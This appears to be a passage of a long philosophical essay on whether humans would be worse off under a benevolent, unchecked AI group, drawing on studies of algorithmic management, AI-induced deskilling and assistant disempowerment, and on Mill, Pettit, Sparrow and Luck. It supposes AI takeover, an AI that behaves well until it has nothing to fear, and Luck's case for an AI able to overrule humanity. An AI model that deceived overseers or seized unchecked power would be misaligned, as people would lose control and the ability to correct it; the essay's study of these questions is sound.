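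*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people were willing to let AI agents do much of a task as long as a human kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

All of this evidence concerns decisions that people were free to keep. People would not have that choice if an AI group had already taken over most decisions. Someone who gladly lets an AI system choose her investments might feel very differently about one that froze her bank account.

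### Workers managed by algorithms

Some employees already work under automated decisions they did not ask for. In *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 survey of 27,242 European workers. The workers said whether their employers used digital devices to monitor them, allocate tasks or shifts automatically, or have other people rate their performance. More than half reported at least one of these practices, and 8% reported all three.

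With each additional practice, the odds that a worker reported a health problem were 6–11% higher, depending on the problem. This difference is small. About 28% of workers reported stress, depression or anxiety, and one more practice would correspond to a rise to about 29.5%. One more ordinary stressor, such as time pressure or bullying, would correspond to a rise from 28% to about 42%. Monitoring was the only practice linked to all five health problems in the study.

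These figures may overstate the effect of monitoring, because the survey questioned each person only once and employers may monitor workers most closely in jobs that are unhealthy for other reasons. They may also understate it, because the analysis held ordinary stressors constant, including lack of autonomy. If monitoring harms people by reducing their autonomy, this adjustment hides part of the harm. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026) proposes that algorithmic management does harm workers in this way, and also by making them fear that AI will replace them.

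The experience of gig workers, such as drivers who get their jobs through an app, resembles what Pettit describes. *Algorithmic management in the global gig economy* (2026) reviews studies that found stress and burnout among them. In interviews and similar research, workers described anxiety and dependence, especially where they could not tell how the system evaluated them. Their earnings also varied widely from week to week. A driver who doesn't know why his rating fell can't know how to raise it, and may accept every job just in case.

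But drivers would probably be anxious about a human dispatcher who was equally secretive and could cut their pay overnight. A company also controls the software and decides what to measure and how much to pay. These studies are therefore evidence about monitoring, opaque rules and insecure income, and only weak evidence about whether it is bad for people to rank below an AI system.

### Whether people would compare themselves with AI

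The experiments on students suggest that this depends largely on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose an AI group outranked all humans equally. If people compared themselves only with other humans, they would be like students with a 4 in a group of 4s, who were about as happy as those with a 6 in a group of 6s. If they saw AI systems as part of their own group, they would be like students with a 4 in a group of 6s, and would be considerably less happy.

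Chess gives some reason to expect the first result. Computers have been better than the best human players for over two decades, but players still measure themselves against other people, and a club champion can be proud of her title even though a phone could beat her. The local-ladder findings also suggest that people care most about their standing among those they know. An AI group that controlled distant industries might affect most people's mood no more than the existence of billionaires does.

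People would find it harder to avoid comparing themselves with AI systems if those systems sat in the same meetings and competed for the same promotions. A manager whose staff took their questions to an AI colleague instead of her would notice the loss of respect whether or not she saw it as a rival. She might mind much more if this happened only to her than if it happened to every manager at once, since her standing among other managers would then be unchanged.

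AI could also affect people's happiness by changing their rank relative to one another. If a few people owned the AI systems or had special access to them, the experiments on rank would apply directly, even if nobody thought of AI as a peer.

### Which harms an AI group could avoid

An AI group could prevent much of the harm that people suffer from lack of personal control without giving up its greater influence. The civil servants with better health could decide how to do their own work, and the nursing-home residents chose plants and film nights. People can have this kind of control without having much say in society's decisions. An AI group could let people organise their own work and homes, and could leave decisions to those who want to make them while taking them over for those who don't.

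It could also reduce uncertainty by publishing its rules, explaining its decisions and giving plenty of notice. If Schulz's results hold more widely, this might help people even where they had no say. But an AI group with unchecked power could change the rules at any time. People who understood this might still worry, though perhaps less each year the rules stayed the same.

Public rules would also reduce people's need to curry favour, as Lovett argues, but monitoring could create a similar pressure. People who knew that a system was scoring their behaviour would have a reason to do whatever raised their score, even if the system had no moods to watch. To avoid this, an AI group would have to collect less information about people or keep it from affecting how it treated them.

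The sense of inferiority would be harder to prevent, because a more influential group can't easily stop people from noticing its influence. But the group could avoid titles and ceremonies that rank humans below AI systems, and avoid favouring some humans over others. Low-ranking macaques were harassed and had fewer friendly interactions. AI systems wouldn't have to harass anyone, and people would still have their friends and families unless they came to spend most of their time with AI systems.

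## How having little to decide affects people's abilities

If AIs ruled but left people in charge of their homes and daily routines, they could spare people much of the stress that comes with lack of control. John Stuart Mill thought people would still be worse off under an ideal ruler, because they would lose abilities they no longer had reason to use. If he was right, people might feel fine under AI rule and still end up with worse lives.

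### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill responds to a common saying of his time, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed. He grants for the sake of argument that the monarch makes good laws, appoints the best people and keeps taxes light. He thinks this is a lot to grant, because the monarch would have to know what every branch of government was doing in every district. An AI group might come much closer to this than any king. But Mill intends his argument to hold even if the despot governs perfectly.

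Mill argues that few people enjoy thinking for its own sake, so most study a question only if their conclusions might have some practical effect. Under a despot, hardly anyone can expect this in public affairs. Someone who worked out a better way to drain a marsh could at most suggest it, and could not hope that anyone in power would hear of it unless they already had an established reputation. People therefore stop informing themselves, and then they lose the ability to judge. They may still pick up facts about public affairs, but their understanding is superficial, like what someone who has never held a tool knows about carpentry.

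Their character suffers too, according to Mill. "The food of feeling is action", he writes, meaning that people come to care about things by doing something for them. Someone with nothing to do for his country will not care about it. People turn to their material interests and, once they have enough, to amusement. Even religion shrinks to a concern with one's own salvation. Mill concludes that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people more. He thinks nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

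Mill allows some exceptions. Running a household or a business takes some intelligence, and scientists and officials go on thinking. A despot might also permit a free press and let people manage local affairs, which would remove many of the evils of despotism. But people who could form their own opinions would sometimes oppose him. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot; otherwise, he would have to suppress them or enter a conflict that Mill expects him to lose.

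### Tocqueville's mild power

Two decades earlier, Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, had imagined a government that guarantees people's safety, foresees their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main concerns. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this government tries to keep people in childhood. It surrounds them with small, complicated rules until they give up exercising their will, though it seldom forces anyone to act.

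Mill's despot takes over public decisions but leaves people some practice in making private ones, whereas Tocqueville's government also takes over much of private life. Tocqueville thinks this is especially dangerous because people experience a loss of freedom in small matters every day, but in great matters only occasionally. He would be inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, if people could be sure of keeping it in one without the other.

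He also denies that elections solve the problem, because people who manage nothing for themselves cannot be expected to choose good rulers. He wants local bodies, private associations, courts and a free press to give people more to do and more protection.

Roman emperors could rob or kill almost anyone, but Tocqueville thought that they, like all ancient rulers, lacked the information and administration to direct daily life across an empire. AI systems that could follow each person's affairs would not have this limitation, and people might ask them to manage those affairs.

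### Whether less influence means less practice

These arguments would apply to an AI group only if people with less influence got less practice making decisions, less practice weakened their abilities, and weaker abilities made their lives worse.

A fall in humans' share of influence to 1% does not by itself deprive anyone of practice. A voter in a national election can already be almost certain that her vote won't change the result, so by Mill's reasoning she has little motive to study the issues. She gets more practice from decisions that depend on her, such as a jury verdict. Mill ends the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government* by saying that any participation, "even in the smallest public function", is useful.

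If a group of AIs governed, people could still have as many decisions to make in local organisations as they do today. With ten times their old income, they could run theatres, football leagues and village councils. Someone who has to persuade forty choir members to accept a smaller budget practises persuasion and compromise, whoever governs the country. Mill would reply that private business trains people only within a narrow range of ideas. It's true that serving on a choir committee teaches nobody about war or monetary policy, but most citizens of democracies don't decide those either.

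Losing work would probably reduce people's practice at making decisions more than losing political influence would. Many adults make more decisions with visible results at work than as citizens, and in the running case AI systems take over most of the work. Hobbies could replace some of this practice, but people can drop a hobby as soon as it becomes difficult.

People can also keep their political abilities without political power. For more than half a century before 1965, most Black Southerners could not vote, but they ran churches, colleges and civil rights organisations, and their campaigns helped bring about the Voting Rights Act. Mill could answer that harsh treatment kept them determined and that a kind ruler would have made them complacent. Even so, they show that people can keep the ability to organise and argue if they have somewhere to practise it.

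### Doctors who work with AI

Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI weakens skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors became worse at working without AI after using it.

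That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using the software for some procedures, and looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

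Each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to do one within three months. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. But the doctors might have missed more adenomas simply because they were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

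A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The seven less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The rates for the six experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

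Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed at most 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

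People may be more likely to lose skills they stop using altogether. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Other people may never learn the skills. In a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The difference was especially large on questions about finding errors in code. Over several generations, failing to learn could matter more than forgetting, since people born after AI systems took over would have no earlier practice to fall back on.

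### Go players who learned from AI

Professional players of the board game Go improved after AI surpassed them. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used another superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied 1,242 professionals and also found that their moves improved after the first public release of a strong AI program.

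The players did more than memorise the program's moves. In the larger study, about 60% of moves differed from the program's choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game had followed a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Players also departed from familiar sequences sooner, and with better results. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index, but afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points.

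Recent accounts are less positive. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by copying an AI program's moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the program's move more than 37% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of copying, because professionals in the study of 5.8 million moves matched the program about 40% of the time, though that study covered only the first sixty moves of each game. A commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* says that players who turn to Go programs miss the conversations they would have had with one another, because the programs can't talk about a game afterwards.

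Go players were able to improve because AI did not take over their decisions. They study with a program, but in a tournament they have to choose every move themselves and lose if they choose badly. They therefore have a motive to think, which Mill's despot takes away from his subjects. Their example shows that people's abilities don't have to decline when AI systems far surpass them.

But people watch Go tournaments to see humans play, which protects the players from being replaced by AI. Few other activities have this protection. Patients, for example, want their adenomas found, and most probably care much less whether a person or an AI finds them.

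### When weaker abilities make life worse

Losing a skill can be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Similarly, if doctors get worse at unassisted colonoscopy, patients suffer only when the software is off. Suppose, for illustration, that the software raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when doctors use it, and that their reliance on it lowers the rate by 6 points when they don't. If doctors use it for a fraction *p* of procedures, the average rate changes by

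8*p* − 6(1 − *p*)

percentage points. This is positive if *p* is more than about 43%. If doctors always had the software, patients would be better off however bad doctors became at working without it.

People under an AI group could not be sure that its help would continue, because the systems might fail or the group might decide to stop helping. People who could still grow food, treat the sick and run a power station would suffer less if the help ended, and the group would have less to threaten them with. Similarly, in Mill's example, the Romans most needed their lost spirit when a worse emperor came to power.

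Some abilities are also harder to replace than navigation. A woman who can't tell what she wants from the next ten years can ask an AI system, but she needs some of the same judgement to recognise whether its answer suits her. And if developing one's abilities is part of a good life, as some objective list theorists think, losing them is bad even if AI never fails. This would not make political abilities essential, however, because a violinist or a carpenter can develop demanding abilities without governing anyone.

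Mill's claim that powerless people stop caring about anything beyond their private comfort is harder to accept, because it conflicts with another of his claims, that any real education makes people want to control their own affairs. He observes that Jesuits educated the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who still came to want freedom. If education can do this under a despot, people do not need political power to develop their minds or care about politics.

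### Decisions people hand over to an assistant

People already ask AI assistants to make the small decisions that worried Tocqueville. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. An AI model rated this risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

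Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, appeared to send its words unchanged, and came back for the next message. These conversations ran for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. Claude gave these users the instructions they asked for, and generally didn't pressure them into relying on it this way.

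The study can't show whether these people became less able to decide for themselves, because it looked at each conversation separately. Someone who often asks for help may have been indecisive to begin with.

The researchers also looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude and acted on them. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted against their own values, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified many of these cases from expressions of regret.

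People can like an arrangement that serves them badly, and they are least likely to notice the harm when it has damaged their judgement. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message scripted by an AI assistant can learn not to trust the script. But if an assistant has convinced her that her colleagues are spying on her, she may be grateful for the warning and rate it highly. If an AI group that governed people asked them whether they were content, high approval might mean that it governed well, or that they could no longer judge whether it did.

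The ratings don't show that most of these satisfied users were wrong, though. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also classify some sensible advice as disempowering. In an invented exchange from a related test, a user is tired, hasn't eaten and has a report due, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop and eat. The other gives the same advice but adds that the user knows the situation best. The researchers count only the first as supporting disempowerment, but a hungry person might reasonably prefer it. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, which would fit the experiments in which some people paid not to choose.

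Evidence on how people fare later would be more useful than ratings. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials, by Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025), on the psychological effects of sustained AI use. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to health or well-being. In the second, people readily followed the AI's personal advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

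### Keeping people in practice

An AI group that wanted people to keep their abilities would have to let them make decisions with real consequences, including bad ones. Go players learn partly by losing, and a village council would have little reason to think carefully if an AI system rescued it from every mistake. A benevolent AI group might find it hard to hold back when it could easily prevent a mistake, but it would have to act like the parent in Tocqueville's comparison, who lets children make some mistakes because they will eventually have to manage on their own.

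Mill predicts that people who kept their abilities in this way would want more control. He thinks a human despot who educated his subjects would eventually have to grant it, because he could not hold out against a whole nation. An AI group that did not depend on people's work or obedience could refuse indefinitely, even if people were able to govern themselves and wanted to.

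## What is wrong with benevolent rule if the ruled are well off

Suppose an AI group rules humans benevolently, with nothing to check its power, and spares them all the harms that usually come with having little influence. It keeps them rich and healthy, publishes its rules, leaves people enough decisions to stay practiced at making them, and interferes in their lives only for their good. Any complaint they still have must be about something other than poverty, illness or fear.

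If freedom or influence is part of well-being, people who are otherwise well off under a benevolent ruler still lack part of a good life. So we should compare lives that differ only in freedom, influence and rank. Having less of these might make people's lives go worse, or the ruler's position might wrong them even if their lives go no worse.

### The kindly master

Republican philosophers usually start with the example of a slave whose master is kind, which Pettit traced to the Romans in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion. They use it to argue against the view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them.

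The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on that view, slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. The view also implies that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and avoiding trouble. Republicans accept that these slaves are better off than others in some respects, but deny that they are freer. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

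People under an AI group could learn to read it, as a slave learns to read his master's moods. They might learn which requests the group grants and how to phrase them, and get their way more often each year, but the group would have as much power over them as before.

For centuries, advisers wrote books to teach princes to be good. Republican theorists instead want to curb a master's power or make people less dependent on him.

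Someone who equates freedom with non-interference can still object to a kind master. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, argues that domination lowers the value of a slave's freedom rather than its quantity. For example, a slave whose master lets him travel this year is free to travel, but that freedom is worth less to him if he can't count on having it next year. This explanation would not apply if the master were certain to remain kind.

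The example of the kindly master also doesn't show that non-domination is all that matters. The encyclopedia describes a community that regulates even the smallest details of life through public rules that nobody can bend. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but most people would not want to live there. They might reasonably prefer a benevolent AI group that left them alone to an elected council that controlled their daily routines.

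### Why Kolodny separates rank from welfare

Kolodny reaches his complaint about rank by ruling out other explanations. As Wilson describes the argument, people have claims to improvement, which call on others to make their situation better, for example by providing safety, goods or a chance to hold office. They also have claims against invasion, which limit what others may do to their bodies and perhaps their property. Kolodny asks whether these claims can explain why a state has to justify itself to the people it governs.

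Kolodny imagines an ideal state that satisfies everyone's claims to improvement, so nobody can complain that it should have done more for them. It still uses force, but on the accounts of natural rights that he finds plausible, most of this force is justified defence, as when police stop an assault. Much of what a state does, such as running libraries, need not involve force. People under the ideal state therefore have no complaint about force or about unmet claims to improvement, yet the state still seems to need a justification. Kolodny conjectures that this is because some people stand above others.

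If he is right, people can have a complaint against a ruler who gives them everything that would improve their lives. In his replies to critics, Kolodny distinguishes having no master from having what one needs for a fulfilling life. A solitary hermit has no master, but lacks love and friendship, which require other people. The humans under a benevolent AI group are in the opposite position. (Kolodny himself would not call the AI group their superior, because he thinks only natural persons can be superiors.)

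The argument depends on there being no other explanation, but people might have a claim to govern themselves that is neither a claim to improvement nor a claim against inferiority. Wilson also observes that Kolodny mostly shows that we already care about inequality rather than explaining what is bad about it, so someone could respond by caring less. Our conviction that every state needs a justification comes from experience with human states, none of which has been ideal, so it might not be reliable for an ideal state.

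Wilson adds his own reason to value equality, which is that people are vulnerable to one another, and treating one another as equals assures them that nobody will try to put them down. This explains much of what is wrong with ordinary hierarchies, but it applies less to a ruler that people have very good reason to trust.

### Berlin on the search for status

People who demand freedom may want what Isaiah Berlin, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, calls status or recognition, rather than to be left alone. Those who seek recognition want others to see them as responsible agents whose will counts because they are entitled to have it count, and not to ignore them, patronise them or treat them as a statistic. Someone can live in comfort without such recognition, and can have it while others dislike or even persecute her.

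Berlin uses this desire to explain why people may prefer misrule by a member of their own race or class, who sees them as rivals and therefore as equals, to good treatment by someone from a remoter group who does not see them that way. He mentions citizens of newly independent Asian and African states who complained less about rude officials of their own nation than they had about a "cautious, just, gentle, well meaning administrator from outside".

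He thinks these people knew what they wanted but were wrong to call it liberty. They wanted recognition, which means being understood and belonging, whereas liberty means holding others off. Kolodny is also sceptical of the idea, which he associates with Hegel, that recognition by others is a kind of freedom.

The desire for status explains why even good decisions could insult people. Immanuel Kant called paternalism the greatest despotism imaginable, and Berlin thinks it is despotic because it denies that people are entitled to live by their own purposes, wise or not. An AI group would insult people in this way if it had a policy of overruling them whenever it knew better. It could know far more than people without insulting them, just as a doctor knows more than her patients and still needs their consent.

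Berlin says that only members of a society to which people feel they belong can give them the recognition they want. If so, people who regarded AI systems as outsiders would gain little from an AI group's respect and would have to look to one another for recognition. But Berlin adds that this recognition gives people the status they seek only if the society is itself sufficiently free from outside control. By this standard, a mayor admired by everyone in town would still lack that status if an AI group could dismiss the whole town council.

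Berlin relies on historical examples and probably exaggerates how many people feel this way. The experiments on students' status also suggest that sharing a low position with one's peers may not hurt much. Berlin could answer that he was describing what people want and fight for, which may differ from what makes them happy.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers took control, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about this have concluded that we should make sure such machines are friendly, meaning that they care about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues from Pettit's republicanism that friendliness would not be enough. His argument concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.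 It has roughly these steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it has no wish to.
3. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest how the agent uses it and, if necessary, stop the agent.
4. Humans could not stop a superintelligence, however friendly it was.
5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate humans and make them unfree.
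6. Freedom is important enough that this is a strong reason not to build one.

The third step addresses the objection that a friendly AI's power may not be arbitrary, since the AI would interfere only when this served people's interests. Sparrow replies that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator, because he can end their freedom whenever he decides to.

Sparrow accepts that an AI could usefully ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, like an executive that serves a legislature. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers have to give reasons that citizens accept and lose their power if they fail to. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Nothing would force a superintelligence to give way to people's objections, even if it listened carefully to every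 one.

Sparrow takes the fourth step from the literature on superintelligence and says it is an article of faith there. His argument therefore depends on that step. If people could build a superintelligence they could reliably overrule, they could avoid domination.

The hardest case is an AI that is certain never to want to harm humans. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but says the AI would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow isn't sure such a limited machine would count as an agent, and he doubts anyone could impose those limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might differ from people's own and nobody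 could correct it.

This exception seems too generous for a republican, because an AI that couldn't harm people could still overrule them for their own good whenever it liked. Sparrow relies on a 1997 passage in which Pettit described arbitrary interference as interference that doesn't have to track people's interests as they see them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of Pettit's wording there was misleading, and that power is arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control it. On that view, people need control over what an AI does for their benefit, even if it can't harm them.

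Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people might have to accept that they should become an AI's pets, as long as they see this as a threat and not a promise, so he does not claim that freedom outweighs everything else. He also suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination partly because powerful technology companies and their founders fund much of the work. That might explain the oversight, but it does not support his argument.

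### Luck's comparison with God

The same reasoning seems to show that we should not want a good God to exist. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) develops this objection using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know the best action and have no irrational impulses to stop it from taking that action.

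Luck argues that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to this God too. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people would have no control over the interference, even if God meant well. God might consult people, but they could not remove God from power. They also could not meet God as equals, so they would fail Pettit's eyeball test. Anyone who would like a good God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, must therefore reject some step in Sparrow's argument.

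Luck also uses the comparison to answer Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI with fixed motives would be an agent. A perfectly good God could not want to do anything immoral, but believers don't usually think this makes God less of an agent. Most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too.

Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for instance, compared life under God to life under a dictatorship that people could not escape even by dying. Others could welcome God and still fear AI, with good reason, because Swinburne's God is good by definition, while the builders of an AI can only hope that they have made it good. But that reason is about risk, and Sparrow thinks that domination is bad even without risk.

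Luck's own solution is to deny that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which new technologies have made humans decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They will destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against human interests and stop them. Luck thinks it is better for the AI to have this power, even though it then dominates them. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as people can have while a ruler can still interfere for the right reasons.

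Luck thinks such a ruler should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because preventing so small a wrong would not be worth the loss of freedom.

The example shows that someone should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that anyone should have unchecked power over people's lives. Courts can stop a murderer without dominating citizens, provided the citizens control the law. Luck could reply that human control would be useless here, since humanity as a whole is the criminal. But the aliens could share control, for instance through a court that both sides had set up. The AI also interferes for the aliens' sake, so overruling people for their own good when they threaten nobody else would need a separate argument.

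### Parents and children

Luck's more familiar example of acceptable domination is the family. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that some domination is unavoidable. A state could remove parents' power to act against their children's interests with impunity only by sacrificing more important things, including adequate care and intimacy. For example, it might have to put an inspector in every home, which would make few children better off.

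The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar objection to republicanism by pointing out that a relationship can be very valuable as a whole without being good in every part. To show that parents' arbitrary power is good, one would have to show that family life would be worse if parents had less of it and everything else stayed the same. That is doubtful, since children benefited when the law gave them rights against their parents. Gheaus's argument is consistent with this reply, because she treats domination as a drawback that people should keep small.

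The comparison between parents and AI is limited. Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and uses the family only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He doesn't argue that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, though he notes that someone could. Parents' power also shrinks as their children grow up, while a benevolent AI group's power over humans might never end.

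Luck claims only that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent to dominate people, the loss of freedom would not be what made its existence bad. He is not confident that it would be that kind of agent, and he says that it might still be very bad.

### Whether pets have anything to complain about

Sparrow takes it for granted that the pets of kind owners are in a bad position. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that liberty is good for most animals only as a means to other things, such as avoiding suffering. On this view, a dog with a comfortable home and plenty of exercise is not harmed merely because its owner could lock it in.

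Cochrane thinks most adult humans are different because they are autonomous, meaning that they can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. He supports this with two cases. The hero of the film *The Truman Show* enjoys his life, unaware that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. In the other case, a woman's owner has raised her to think her life is worth less than his, and she gets what she most wants by serving him. Cochrane thinks both would be better off with liberty.

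If Cochrane is right, the comparison with pets is misleading, but Sparrow's conclusion about humans may still be correct, because what is harmless for a dog can be bad for a person. The human interest in liberty depends on people's own abilities, so an AI group could not excuse its rule by pointing out that it surpasses humans as far as humans surpass dogs.

Cochrane's view also implies that a ruler cannot take away people's liberty and leave their well-being unchanged, because liberty is part of their well-being. But he means three things by liberty: freedom from interference, control over one's own life, and freedom from domination. His cases support the first two much more strongly than the third. The television producers constantly manipulate Truman, and the woman's owner has shaped her ambitions. Someone whose benevolent ruler never deceived her or interfered with her could form, revise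 and pursue whatever plans she liked. The cases therefore don't show that she would be worse off merely because the ruler could interfere.

Cochrane adds that autonomous people may choose to let others make some of their decisions. This weakens the objection to AI rule that people had freely chosen, particularly if they could change their minds.

*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* disputes the contrast between humans and animals. It defends a negative or republican conception of liberty and suggests that any being capable of agency has an interest in it. In that case, even well-treated pets have grounds for complaint, and presumably AI agents would too. People who kept an AI agent under their unchecked power would protect their own freedom at the expense of the agent's, and Sparrow also sees a deep tension between the two.

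### Risk and power

People under an unchecked ruler have reason to worry that it will turn hostile one day. If the chance of this is *p* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the yearly chance *p* is 0.1%, the risk is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. To keep the risk below 1% over a century, *p* would have to be about 0.01% or less.

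The formula assumes that the yearly chance never changes. Suppose instead that people see a 90% chance that the ruler is completely reliable and a 10% chance that it is unreliable, with a 1% chance of turning hostile each year. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the risk over a century is only about 6.3%. If a century passed without trouble, people could also lower their estimate of the chance that the ruler was unreliable from 10% to about 4%. But this reasoning fails if a hostile AI would behave well until it had nothing to fear, because it would look the same as a friendly one in the early years.

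Risk alone does not always count against a benevolent ruler, because elected governments can turn on their citizens too. If the chance of that were 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century, people who cared only about safety should prefer an AI group with a yearly risk of 0.1%.

According to Pettit, the ruler's power gives people a second reason for concern, which would remain even if there were no risk of interference. Critics of republicanism, including William Paley in the eighteenth century and several philosophers since, claim that freedom from domination is only another name for security against interference. If they are right, people have no reason for concern once interference is certain never to happen. Republicans answer that someone with an exceptionally good master has that security but is still subject to the master's power.

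This answer is true, but it mostly repeats the claim in dispute. People under a ruler that is certain never to harm them are safe and don't need to watch its moods or flatter it. They will get anything reasonable they ask for, but they lack the power to enforce a demand for it. So when there is no risk of harm, the republican complaint looks a lot like a complaint about standing, which is closer to what Kolodny and Berlin describe than to a fear of interference.

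People's intuitions about such a perfect ruler may also be unreliable. Everyone who has ever had a master had some reason to fear him, so we may be imagining a little risk even in a case that is supposed to have none. The complaint about power seems real, but much weaker against a perfect ruler than against any realistic one.

People can have this complaint even if a benevolent ruler has done nothing wrong. Pettit points out that people who complain about a social arrangement may be appealing to someone who could fix it rather than accusing anyone of creating it. People could therefore ask the AI group to accept a check on its power without blaming it for having that power. If it refused because it would govern better without one, it would be deciding for them how much their freedom was worth.

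### Whether weaker people could check the ruler

An AI group that agreed to a check on its power might still be too capable for humans to control. People often control others who know much more than they do. Patients can sue a surgeon although they couldn't perform the operation, and shareholders who couldn't run an airline can replace its directors. They can do this because judges, lawyers and rival experts help them. Humans would probably need similar help from AI systems, and would then have to be able to trust or control those systems.

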